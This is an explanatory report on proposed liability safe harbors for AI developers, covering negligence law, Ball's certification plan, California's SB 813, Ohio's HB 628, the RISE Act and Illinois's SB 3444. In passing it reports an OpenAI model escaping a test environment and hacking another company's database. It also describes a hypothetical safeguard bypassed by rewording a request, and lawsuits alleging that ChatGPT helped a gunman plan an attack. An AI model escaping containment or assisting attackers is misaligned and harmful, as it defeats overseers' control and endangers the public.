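# Liability Safe Harbors for AI Developers in Exchange for Transparency or Certification

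## What does a liability safe harbor protect an AI developer from?

A liability safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from some lawsuits as long as it meets stated conditions. Several American proposals would offer one to AI developers who pass a private certification or publish details of their models.

The policy analyst Dean Ball's 2025 plan for private governance and California's SB 813 rely on certification, while Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 relies on disclosure. These safe harbors would mostly protect developers from tort suits. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which an injured person can sue for damages. These suits compensate victims, and the threat of them gives companies a reason to be careful.

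The most important tort here is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Stricter rules might also apply. The maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product.

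### Negligence and other people's crimes

To win a negligence case, the injured person (the claimant) must prove four elements. First, the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, which is often easy to prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, explains that California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care. The duty to protect others from purely financial or emotional harm is much narrower than the duty to protect their bodies and property. Second, the defendant breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would have taken. Third, the breach caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it and the connection is close enough for a court to hold the defendant liable. Fourth, the claimant suffered damage of a kind that courts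 compensate.

A user's crime makes it harder for a plaintiff to establish that the developer owed a duty and caused the harm. Judges decide whether a duty exists, and they sometimes use that decision to stop a whole category of cases before a jury hears them. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, on the sale of cars and guns. Sellers can foresee that some buyers will drive irresponsibly or misuse guns, yet courts have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licenses. An AI developer can argue that it is in the same position as the car dealer.

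On causation, the developer argues that the criminal, not the company, caused the harm. Lawyers call a later act that breaks the chain of causation, and so ends the liability of whoever was careless earlier, a superseding cause. Whether a third party's act qualifies depends largely on whether it was foreseeable. If a landlord ignores complaints about a broken lock on a building's front door and a burglar walks in, the landlord probably remains liable, because burglary is the obvious danger of a broken lock. If a stranger walks in and poisons the water tank instead, a court might well decide that nobody could have expected it and that the landlord is not liable.

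Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, apply this reasoning to AI. A developer would find it hard to call serious misuse unforeseeable, because experts have warned of it and many developers acknowledge the possibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that many courts would therefore let a jury decide whether the developer took adequate precautions. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some courts have shielded gun makers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable or hard to administer. States could differ as widely on AI developers' liability as they have on gun makers'.

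### Where the law stands at the end of 2026

The law on developers' liability for misuse remains unsettled. Ramakrishnan finds it unclear how much liability developers should bear even for misuse they could foresee. Some in the industry apparently believe they should bear none, a view Ramakrishnan rejects as indefensible.

Courts are now hearing cases that could supply an answer. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death suits (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). One of the most direct tests of duty is a Florida suit by a widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where he would find the most victims (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass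 shooting*). The plaintiffs allege, in a complaint quoted by CyberScoop, that the chatbot's unsafe condition was a "substantial factor" in the harm. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October the two sides were arguing over whether the First Amendment protects the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

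It is harder to say that OpenAI could not have known of the danger before the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because the company had already banned the shooter's account. The shooter then opened a second one (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The question in these suits is therefore what a company must do once its own staff have flagged a dangerous person, which is narrower than whether misuse in general is foreseeable. The California court may never answer it, because OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, and a dismissal for that reason would not resolve duty or causation. A federal judge has since ordered the release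 of the shooter's ChatGPT records with most redactions removed, but that ruling concerns only the secrecy of the records (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*).

Other rulings have also gone against AI companies without settling the point. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit proceed against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) explains that the issue was whether the federal case should give way to parallel suits in state court. A year earlier, a court ruled that Character.AI and Google must face a mother's suit (*Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, Claims Journal, 2025). That case concerned a user's own death, not a crime against someone else, and the companies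 have since agreed to settle it.

### Three kinds of harm

Shootings and murders are cases of misuse, in which a customer or other outsider uses a model to harm someone. The safe-harbor proposals also address harms that arise in other ways, and protection written for one kind of harm may not cover another.

In cases of professional error, nobody intends harm. A doctor consults a model, the model suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. The doctor's decision comes between the developer and the harm, as the criminal's does in misuse, but the doctor owes the patient a duty of care and may be sued too. An honest mistake is easier to foresee than a crime, so it is less likely to end the developer's liability. The harder issue is usually whether the developer breached its duty of care, since a careful developer can still produce a model that is sometimes wrong.

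The remaining kind is harm from the developer's own use of a model, or from its loss of control over one. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers prompting a model to create a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Something similar had happened by 2026. Ramakrishnan cites an OpenAI model that escaped a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database. No customer is involved in such cases, so the developer cannot point to a customer's crime as a superseding cause. Product liability also fits poorly, because the developer has not sold anything. Theft of a model falls between this kind of harm and misuse, because a criminal intervenes but the developer's alleged carelessness was in how it stored the model.

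### Four strengths of protection

Legislators can protect a developer to very different degrees. The strongest form is immunity, which bars a class of claims even if the developer was careless. An affirmative defense defeats a claim if the developer proves a particular fact, even if the claimant has otherwise proved their case. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court accepts a conclusion, such as that the developer took due care, unless the claimant produces enough evidence against it. The weakest form lets the court weigh the developer's compliance with a standard as evidence of care.

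A safe harbor's legal label does not always show how much protection it gives. The March 2025 version of SB 813 created an affirmative defense, but a defendant only had to prove that the model held a valid certificate at the time of the injury. The committee's analysts reasonably called this "near total immunity", because a certificate is easy to prove and the defense would have applied however careless the developer had been. A defense with more demanding conditions, such as continued compliance with the certifier's rules, would leave the claimant much more to contest.

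The bill's author then agreed to replace the defense with a presumption of due care, which a claimant could overcome with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". This is a much larger retreat than it may look, because a negligence claimant already has to prove carelessness, and a presumption that gives way to contrary evidence adds little to that. It would matter more where the claimant has little evidence beyond the model's own misbehavior. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, and a statutory presumption of care might cancel that inference. A legislature could also strengthen the presumption, for instance by requiring clear and convincing evidence to overcome it. Even then, it would not help against a strict product-liability claim that does not depend on care, whereas immunity from all injury claims would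 defeat that claim.

A safe harbor that only treats compliance as evidence of reasonable care hardly changes the law. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group that opposed SB 813, pointed out that a company can already argue that it met its duty by following a certifier's standards. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, courts usually treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and compliance with regulatory requirements as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A certificate is therefore useful evidence for a developer even without a safe harbor.

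Safe harbors usually have exceptions for bad conduct, and the breadth of those exceptions can matter as much as the form of the protection. The narrowest exception is for intent, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant wanted to cause the harm or knew it was practically certain to follow. Recklessness covers a defendant who knew of a serious risk, or knew facts that made it obvious, and carried on even though a precaution would have been a small burden compared with the risk. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care, and the claimant can generally prove it without showing what anyone at the company knew or thought. States draw the line between gross negligence and recklessness in different places. The March 2025 version of SB 813 had an exception only for intentional misconduct, so even a reckless developer would have kept its protection if it had a valid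 certificate.

### One theft under four rules

Imagine that a thief gets a certified model to write malware, then uses it to break into a trading firm's cryptocurrency wallets and steal $40 million. For three months before the theft, security researchers had warned the developer that a simple rewording of a request would get past the model's safeguard against writing malware, but the developer didn't act. The thief has vanished, and the firm sues the developer for negligence.

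Without any safe harbor, the firm has a serious but difficult case. It must persuade the judge that the developer owed it a duty. The developer will reply that it is not responsible for thieves, just as a car dealer is not responsible for bad drivers, and it may add that the loss is purely financial. (Ramakrishnan suggests that this second objection would be stronger if the thief had taken a customer's money from a bank.) The firm must also prove that ignoring the reports was unreasonable, that the theft was foreseeable, and that a repaired safeguard would have prevented it. The reports are excellent evidence of carelessness and foreseeability, but they do not show that the thief needed this model. The developer will say that another model, or a competent programmer, would have done just as well.

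If certified models had immunity that covered stolen cryptocurrency, proving carelessness would no longer help the firm, because its claim would survive only if it fit an exception. Immunity limited to "property damage" might not cover the theft. If the exception covered intent alone, the firm would have to prove that the developer wanted the theft or was practically certain it would happen, and three months of unread email would prove neither. An exception for recklessness would give the firm a real chance if it could show that someone responsible had read the reports and understood the danger. Under an exception for gross negligence, the firm could argue that leaving a known hole open for three months was an extreme departure from ordinary care, regardless of who had read the reports. It would still have to prove duty, causation and damage.

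If the safe harbor is an affirmative defense, the firm must first prove every element of negligence, and the developer must then prove that it qualifies for protection. If a valid certificate is enough to qualify, the developer wins by producing it, unless the firm proves that an exception applies. If the developer must also show that it followed the certifier's rules, and those rules required it to investigate reports of bypassed safeguards, the defense fails because the developer's own records show that it did not investigate.

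Under a rebuttable presumption like the one in the amended SB 813, the court first assumes that the developer took due care. The firm offers the researchers' reports and the developer's silence as evidence to the contrary. If the judge finds that this evidence contradicts the presumption, the presumption no longer applies and the firm must prove its case in the ordinary way. The presumption does not cover duty or causation, so the developer can still win by persuading the court that the thief's crime was a superseding cause.

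If compliance counts only as evidence, the jury sees the certificate and the ignored reports together and decides how much weight to give each. It might take the certificate as a sign that a careful company made one mistake, or it might conclude that the certifier never tested for the bypass. The firm has to prove the same things it would without a safe harbor.

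## How would certification earn protection under Dean Ball's plan and California's SB 813?

Ball published his plan in April 2025, a few weeks after SB 813 became an AI bill. His plan would protect certified developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. SB 813 originally offered certified developers much broader protection from lawsuits, but the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 offered none.

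### Ball's plan, step by step

Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a legislature, preferably Congress, create a commission to license private certifiers. To get a license, a certifier must show technical and legal competence and independence from the AI industry. Each certifier then publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer that wants protection chooses a certifier, shows that it meets that certifier's standards, and submits to an annual audit. In return, the developer is immune from tort claims over harm that others cause by misusing its models.

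The certifier could withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks the rules. The commission would periodically audit and relicense the certifiers, and it could revoke the license of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations. The commission would have no broad power to write rules, and it could consider only the risks that tort law covers, chiefly physical injury and loss of property.

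Ball wants the commission to license several certifiers. He expects advanced AI to change how regulators work, perhaps by generating tests automatically or monitoring companies continuously. He thinks competing organizations would discover these methods sooner than a single agency. Some certifiers could specialize in startups or in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The certificate would cover the whole company, because developers update their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date.

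Much of this comes from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, which Ball credits as one of his largest sources of inspiration. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which could seek certification under the plan.) Hadfield and Clark also imagined licensed private regulators competing for clients, but they would require each company to choose one, though it could switch. Ball makes joining voluntary, so his plan relies on the safe harbor to attract companies.

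### What a certified developer could still be sued for

Under Ball's plan, a developer would lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer in the malware example might lose it for ignoring three months of warnings. The protection would not cover claims under statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, or ordinary corporate liability for things like workplace accidents. A developer would also remain liable for its own use of a model. Ball thinks few would dispute that a company could be sued if its model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding people.

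Ball's plan is less clear about model errors and stolen models. A doctor who follows a model's wrong diagnosis has not misused the model, so the patient should still be able to sue the developer, although Ball does not discuss such errors. A statute would have to specify whether the protection covers crimes committed with a stolen model, because Ball describes the protected harms in one passage as "misuse by others", which would include a thief's crimes, and in another as misuse by users, which might not.

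An earlier version of the plan, in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, offered much broader protection. It would have given a certified developer a safe harbor from all tort liability in the state that adopted it, with the same exceptions for recklessness, deceit and gross negligence. The safe harbor would have covered harm from an escaped model as well as from a misused one.

Ball also describes softer versions of the plan. Legislators could limit the immunity to harms below a ceiling, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the ceiling, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection at all. This would let courts decide liability for the worst disasters, but someone would have to estimate the damage before a trial had established it, and Ball accepts that the statute would need to name a neutral party to do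 so. Legislators could instead replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption for every tort claim, though Ball concedes that some developers might then decide certification was not worth the trouble.

### Would certifiers compete on leniency?

A developer who can choose among certifiers has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Analysts for the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that under SB 813, competing certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients.

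Ball's main way to discourage developers from choosing certifiers known to be lax is collective punishment. If two developers choose the most lenient certifier and a poorly supervised model from one of them causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's license. Both developers then lose their protection.

The threat of revocation is credible against a small certifier caught in collusion, but much less so against a large one that has gradually become lenient. Revocation punishes companies that did nothing wrong, and the more clients a certifier has, the more of the industry loses protection at once. A commission would hesitate to use it against a certifier that serves most of the leading developers. The developers would know this, so their safest course might be to choose the same lax certifier. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct,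 which leaves ordinary leniency largely unpunished.

An example in Ball's newsletter illustrates a related problem. A certifier secretly agrees to overlook one developer's shortcomings, an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users, and the certifier loses its license. The certifier's other, innocent client can find a new one. If switching takes a week, the threat of revocation gives developers little reason to choose a certifier carefully. A year's delay would be a severe penalty, but the commission would be more reluctant to impose it.

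Ball does not specify whether revocation affects claims over harm that has already happened. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, it would not have, because the defense depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury. A developer whose model caused a disaster could have kept its defense against the victims' claims even if the state then shut down the certifier.

One suggested remedy is to make certifiers post capital, which they would forfeit if they certified negligently. A certifier that loses its license loses only future income, which it may care about less than this year's fees. Posted capital is money it already has, and the state could use forfeited capital to compensate victims. The commission could also take a certifier's capital without stripping protection from every client, so it would probably use this penalty more readily. The amount would be hard to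 set, because a sum that a new nonprofit could afford would be tiny compared with a $500 million loss, while a much larger one would keep out the new certifiers that Ball's market needs.

Certifiers' independence is a problem even without competition, because many of the people qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one and may own its shares. Ball suggests requiring them to sell those shares, barring recent industry employees from certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from industry.

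California might not have had much of a market for certifiers anyway. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private governance of AI, sponsored SB 813. According to the Judiciary Committee, Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations had the expertise to become certifiers and named itself as one of them. A coalition of consumer and children's groups doubted that anyone except Fathom could qualify. Ball was a Fathom fellow when he wrote both versions of his plan, though he presented the views as his own and said in the newsletter that he had played no part in drafting any bill. Fathom's ambition to be a certifier does not discredit the idea, but a state with one or two certifiers would get little of the experimentation Ball hopes for. Revoking a certifier's status would also be especially hard, because its clients would have little or no alternative.

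### How SB 813 lost its shield

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill began in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. On March 26 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the contents with a certification scheme. The attorney general would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), for three-year terms. To apply, a certifier would submit a plan for auditing developers and reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping control. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not modify it, and the MROs would audit their own independence.

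The protection in this version was much broader than what Ball proposed in April. Except in cases of intentional misconduct, it covered every claim for personal injury or property damage, whether the harm came from misuse, error or the developer's own use. It also covered defendants other than the developer. In one of the Judiciary Committee's examples, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue that company or the developer. Ball's plan excludes self-driving cars. The committee also thought the protection would block suits under a separate bill on companion chatbots, whereas Ball would have preserved claims created by statute.

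At the April 29 hearing, McNerney agreed to replace this defense with a presumption of due care, which would protect only developers. The MROs would certify particular models and applications, not companies. The attorney general would write minimum requirements for the MROs' plans, and conflict-of-interest rules requiring the MROs to disclose their directors, donors and income from certification.

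The text did not require a claimant's contrary evidence to outweigh the certificate. An internal email about a known flaw, or an expert's testimony that a careful developer would have tested for it, might therefore have been enough to overcome the presumption. Most claimants with a realistic negligence case would have had such evidence, at least after they obtained the company's records.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations thought the presumption might encourage people to sue. That prediction is odd because the presumption favors defendants. The committee held the bill on May 23, and it did not move again until the following January, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

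The amendments of January 5, 2026 removed the presumption. The official digest of that draft, reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026), describes a new state commission that would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), the new name for the certifiers, and mentions no protection from lawsuits. A floor analysis from later that month, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), still warns that the presumption could raise court costs, but that passage is left over from the 2025 fiscal estimate and uses the certifiers' old name, MRO. Its list of the bill's provisions includes no presumption. The bill the Senate passed on January 27 therefore had no liability shield.

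### The industry's objections

Trade associations opposed SB 813 when it offered near-total immunity, and they continued to oppose it after the immunity was removed. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers. It also complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, and that the bill excluded industry from the MROs. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to build on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

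Ball had written in his newsletter that his proposal depends on how much developers benefit from the liability shield. The trade groups' opposition suggests that their members did not value the shield enough to accept this kind of certifier in exchange. This evidence is weak because the groups represent many companies besides frontier developers, and their complaints were mostly about how the scheme would work.

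Once the presumption was gone, TechNet objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The objection was fair because the scheme was voluntary and offered no legal reward, although a certificate might still help a developer win customers. By the summer, the bill would also create a seven-member commission to write safety standards. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber doubted that seven people could understand AI in medicine, finance and every other field. TechNet warned that other states were designing similar schemes with conflicting requirements.

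Legislators accepted part of this criticism. In August they dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

### What the signed Act does

Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to set the requirements for becoming an IVO, so California may have no designated certifier before then. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses at market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. It could still lose a company's business the next year by issuing a harsh report.

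Only one sentence of the Act covers how an audit affects a lawsuit. In a suit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Assembly committee added this wording in July. The wording probably prevents a judge from excluding the audit as irrelevant, but the jury can still give it little weight. Juries could usually have considered such evidence without this sentence. The sentence applies whatever the audit found, so a claimant could also use it to introduce an audit that found problems.

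The Act therefore keeps Ball's government-approved certifiers but drops the liability protection that was meant to attract developers to them. This makes lenient certification less dangerous, because a careless audit cannot bar a victim's claim, though it can still mislead a jury. Developers also have less reason to pay for an audit.

### Ohio kept the shield

Among the later certification bills, Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, offers the strongest protection. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) describes a "rebuttable presumption against liability" for injury and property claims. Its effect is very different from that of California's 2025 presumption, despite the similar name. To overcome it, the claimant must show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that the defendant committed one of the types of misconduct listed in the bill and that this was a proximate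 cause of the injury. The list does not include ordinary negligence or gross negligence, though gross negligence would have ended the protection under Ball's plan.

The list does include intentional, willful or reckless misconduct, misleading the IVO, and failing to make the corrections it ordered. It also includes failing to tell the IVO about newly identified risks or known weaknesses in a safeguard, so the developer in the malware example could lose its protection if it had not passed on the researchers' warnings. This requirement is one of the better ideas in any of these bills, because it gives developers a reason to report bad news. The presumption also applies only to risks that the IVO was licensed to verify and did verify, so a cybersecurity certificate would not help a developer in a suit over a medical error.

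The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* also goes further than California's 2025 text on revocation. It requires the attorney general to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO verified causes a material harm of the type the IVO was meant to prevent. Making revocation mandatory makes the threat more believable. But the bill lets the attorney general first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem if the public interest requires it, and an IVO with many important clients would surely ask for that chance.

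HB 628 is still a proposal. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists three hearings in March 2026 and no committee vote. Fathom and Hadfield both testified in favor at the hearings.

### Studies, pilots and compulsory audits

A 2026 Virginia bill would have created licenses for IVOs, but in February a Senate committee replaced it with a study of whether such a framework was feasible. The enacted measure, the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426*, required the state's technology commission to report by November 1, 2026.

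Connecticut chose a pilot program in SB 5. According to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organizations to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, with an evaluation to follow. Another version of the bill contained a separate "safe harbor program" that would have protected businesses that use AI from liability under the state's privacy and unfair-trade statutes, but it did not offer developers immunity from tort claims.

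U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. As the Assembly committee describes the draft, a federal center would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The center could refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement. Illinois legislators also passed a bill in 2026 that requires annual outside audits of large developers. A legislature that requires audits no longer needs a safe harbor to persuade developers to accept them.

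## What protection would the RISE Act give in exchange for disclosure?

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would give AI developers immunity if they publish documents about their products, without requiring certification. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025 as S. 2081. The immunity would cover errors an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses it to serve a client.

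### Which mistakes the immunity covers

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) defines an "error" as either output that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or a failure to do something the product presents itself as able to do. Foreseeability normally helps the claimant in a negligence case, but here it also helps the developer qualify for immunity, because a patient who proves that the developer should have foreseen the harm has also shown that the bill covers the mistake.

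The immunity applies no matter who the error harms. If an engineer uses a faulty AI model to design a bridge for a city and the bridge collapses under a driver, the driver could not sue the developer, even though the driver never hired the engineer. The engineer probably could not make the developer pay a share of the damages either.

A developer would lose its immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct, but not for gross negligence. The bill also covers only professionals who exercise "independent professional judgment" when they use AI. A patient could argue that a doctor who copied the model's diagnosis without thinking exercised no such judgment, and that the developer therefore has no immunity. On that reading, the developer's protection would depend on how careful the doctor was, which Lummis probably did not intend.

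Where the immunity applies, it would preempt state-law claims. State law would still govern fraud, knowing misrepresentation and anything outside professional use, so a patient could sue a developer that lied in its model card.

The bill therefore does not cover most criminal misuse. A thief who uses a model to write malware is not a licensed professional serving a client, so the thief's victims would keep whatever claims state law gives them. One possible exception is a dishonest financial adviser who has a model write misleading advice for clients, because the developer could argue that the output was an "error" in professional use. But the bill matters to the debate over misuse mainly as an example of how a legislature could grant immunity in exchange for disclosure.

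### What the developer must publish

Before deploying the product, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

The model card must describe the product at least "as rigorously as" the developer's industry peers describe theirs. This standard would be weak if the whole industry published little, though it would rise if competitors started to publish more. The model specification, the more unusual requirement, includes the system prompt, any constitution or similar document used in training, and the instructions given to the human raters whose feedback shapes the model. A doctor could use it to find out, for example, whether the developer had told a medical model to favor a sponsor's drugs.

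The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. The bill has no such allowance for the model card. It also doesn't assign anyone to review the justifications, so the first person to challenge a redaction might be an injured patient's lawyer. If a court then decided that the redacted passage did concern safety, the developer would have failed a condition of its immunity. A developer that expects the court to see the passage therefore has a good reason to redact sparingly.

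The bill doesn't require advance approval of the documents or a minimum level of performance. A developer could disclose that its model misses a third of tumors and still qualify for the safe harbor.

### The 30-day duty to update

A developer must update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. Under the clause on updates, a developer that misses this deadline loses immunity only if its failure to update proximately causes a harm that occurs after the deadline. VentureBeat (2025) omitted this condition when it reported that a developer who misses the deadline loses the shield.

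A claimant might be able to get around this second condition, because the bill also requires the developer to "continuously" maintain its model card and specification. The claimant could argue that a developer with an outdated card never qualified for immunity, whether or not the omission caused any harm. The developer would reply that this reading makes the 30-day clause pointless. A court would probably agree, but the drafters could have avoided the argument.

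### A missed blood clot

Suppose the Act is in force and a developer sells a model that reads chest scans. The developer's documents are all in order at launch. On March 2, its engineers discover that the model often overlooks blood clots in the lungs of pregnant patients. The deadline for an update is April 1, but the developer does not publish one until April 20.

On March 20 a doctor relies on the model and sends a pregnant patient home, where she dies that night. Her family can sue the doctor, but they may well lose, because the doctor had no warning of the flaw and other careful doctors might have trusted the model too. They cannot sue the developer for ordinary negligence, even though it had known about the flaw for 18 days. Their best argument is that the developer was reckless, since it knew of a deadly risk and could easily have emailed hospitals. The developer will answer that Congress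 gave it 30 days, and the bill does not settle which side is right.

On April 10 the same thing happens to a second patient. The deadline has now passed, so the developer's immunity depends on whether an update by April 1 would have saved the patient. If the doctor convinces the court that she reads these updates and would have asked a radiologist to check the scan, the developer loses its immunity. The family can then sue both the doctor and the developer, though they must still prove negligence. The developer is safer if its customers ignore its documentation, because if the doctor admits that she never reads the updates, the missing one made no difference and the developer stays immune.

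A mistake made before the deadline can also cause harm after it, as when the model misreads a scan on March 30 and the patient dies on April 5. An update on April 1 would have helped only if it had prompted the doctor to recheck recent scans.

Once the developer publishes the warning on April 20, it is immune again for harm to new patients unless it was reckless, for instance by leaving such a dangerous product on sale. If a doctor overlooks the warning in May and another patient dies, the patient's family can sue the doctor, who now has a much weaker defense.

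### Can professionals judge a tool from its documents?

Lummis defends the bill by arguing that professionals can take responsibility for a tool if they can find out what it does. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and stresses that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for their own advice. She also argues that differing state liability rules discourage investment in AI for professionals.

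This is persuasive for the May patient, because the developer has described the flaw and the doctor, who can order another test, is best placed to prevent the death. It is much less persuasive for the patient who died in March, because no doctor could have learned of the flaw from the published documents, and a doctor looking at one scan cannot repeat the developer's tests. Even an accurate model card usually gives error rates across many patients, and a doctor cannot determine from those whether the model has misread a particular patient's scan.

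Critics can fairly object that the bill moves risk onto professionals. It leaves malpractice law as it is, but a doctor who is sued would no longer have the developer as a co-defendant to share the cost. If the doctor was careful, the patient may have nobody to sue. Some doctors would avoid the tools as a result, which would undermine Lummis's aim of encouraging their use.

Another objection is that a developer that tested its product badly but described those tests honestly could qualify for the same immunity as one that tested it well. Publishing poor results might drive customers away, and hospitals have staff who can compare model cards before they buy. That gives developers an incentive to test well, but it depends on buyers understanding the documents, whereas a negligence suit lets a court examine the testing itself.

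The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, advised Lummis's office on the draft. Its policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, said the group "tentatively" endorsed the bill but had three reservations, according to VentureBeat. First, a company can keep its specifications secret by accepting liability. Second, thirty days may be too long to wait for an update in a crisis. Third, companies may redact too much, citing intellectual property, so Kokotajlo suggested making them explain why each redaction serves the public interest.

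The first reservation is the most serious because the bill would be least likely to produce disclosure about the models that most worry safety advocates. The immunity is worth most to a company that sells to hospitals and law firms, which might publish its system prompt to get it. A company whose main legal risk comes from consumers or criminals would gain little. Such a company could also publish the specification of a separate medical product and disclose nothing about its most powerful general model.

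As of April 2026, the RISE Act had no cosponsors and had seen no action since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. The bill was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Some newer proposals in Congress would instead increase developers' liability. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

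### Illinois: immunity for the largest disasters

Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, also offered immunity for disclosure, but it covered catastrophes instead of professional errors. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers of frontier models, which it defined as models that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. The protection applied to "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

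Unlike the RISE Act, SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for some of the gravest misuse. Victims could have sued a developer for negligence if terrorists used its model to build a chemical weapon and seriously injured 99 people, but not if they injured 100. Ball's suggested ceiling on immunity would do the reverse, leaving developers liable for the largest harms. SB 3444 would probably not have covered a human hacker's billion-dollar theft, because the theft would have involved neither such a weapon nor a model acting on its own.

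In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report summarizing its risk assessments. It could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. These conditions were weaker than the RISE Act's in several ways:

- The bill did not require the developer to keep following its protocol after release.
- The developer could redact trade secrets, proprietary information and anything needed for the model's security, without justifying each redaction.
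- A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The model did not have to pass the evaluation.
- Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counted, so a developer might have gained immunity in Illinois for documents it already had to publish elsewhere.

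OpenAI testified in support of the bill. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Law professor Anat Lior told Munis that fault typically does not matter when a company's activities are highly dangerous, and that requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low".

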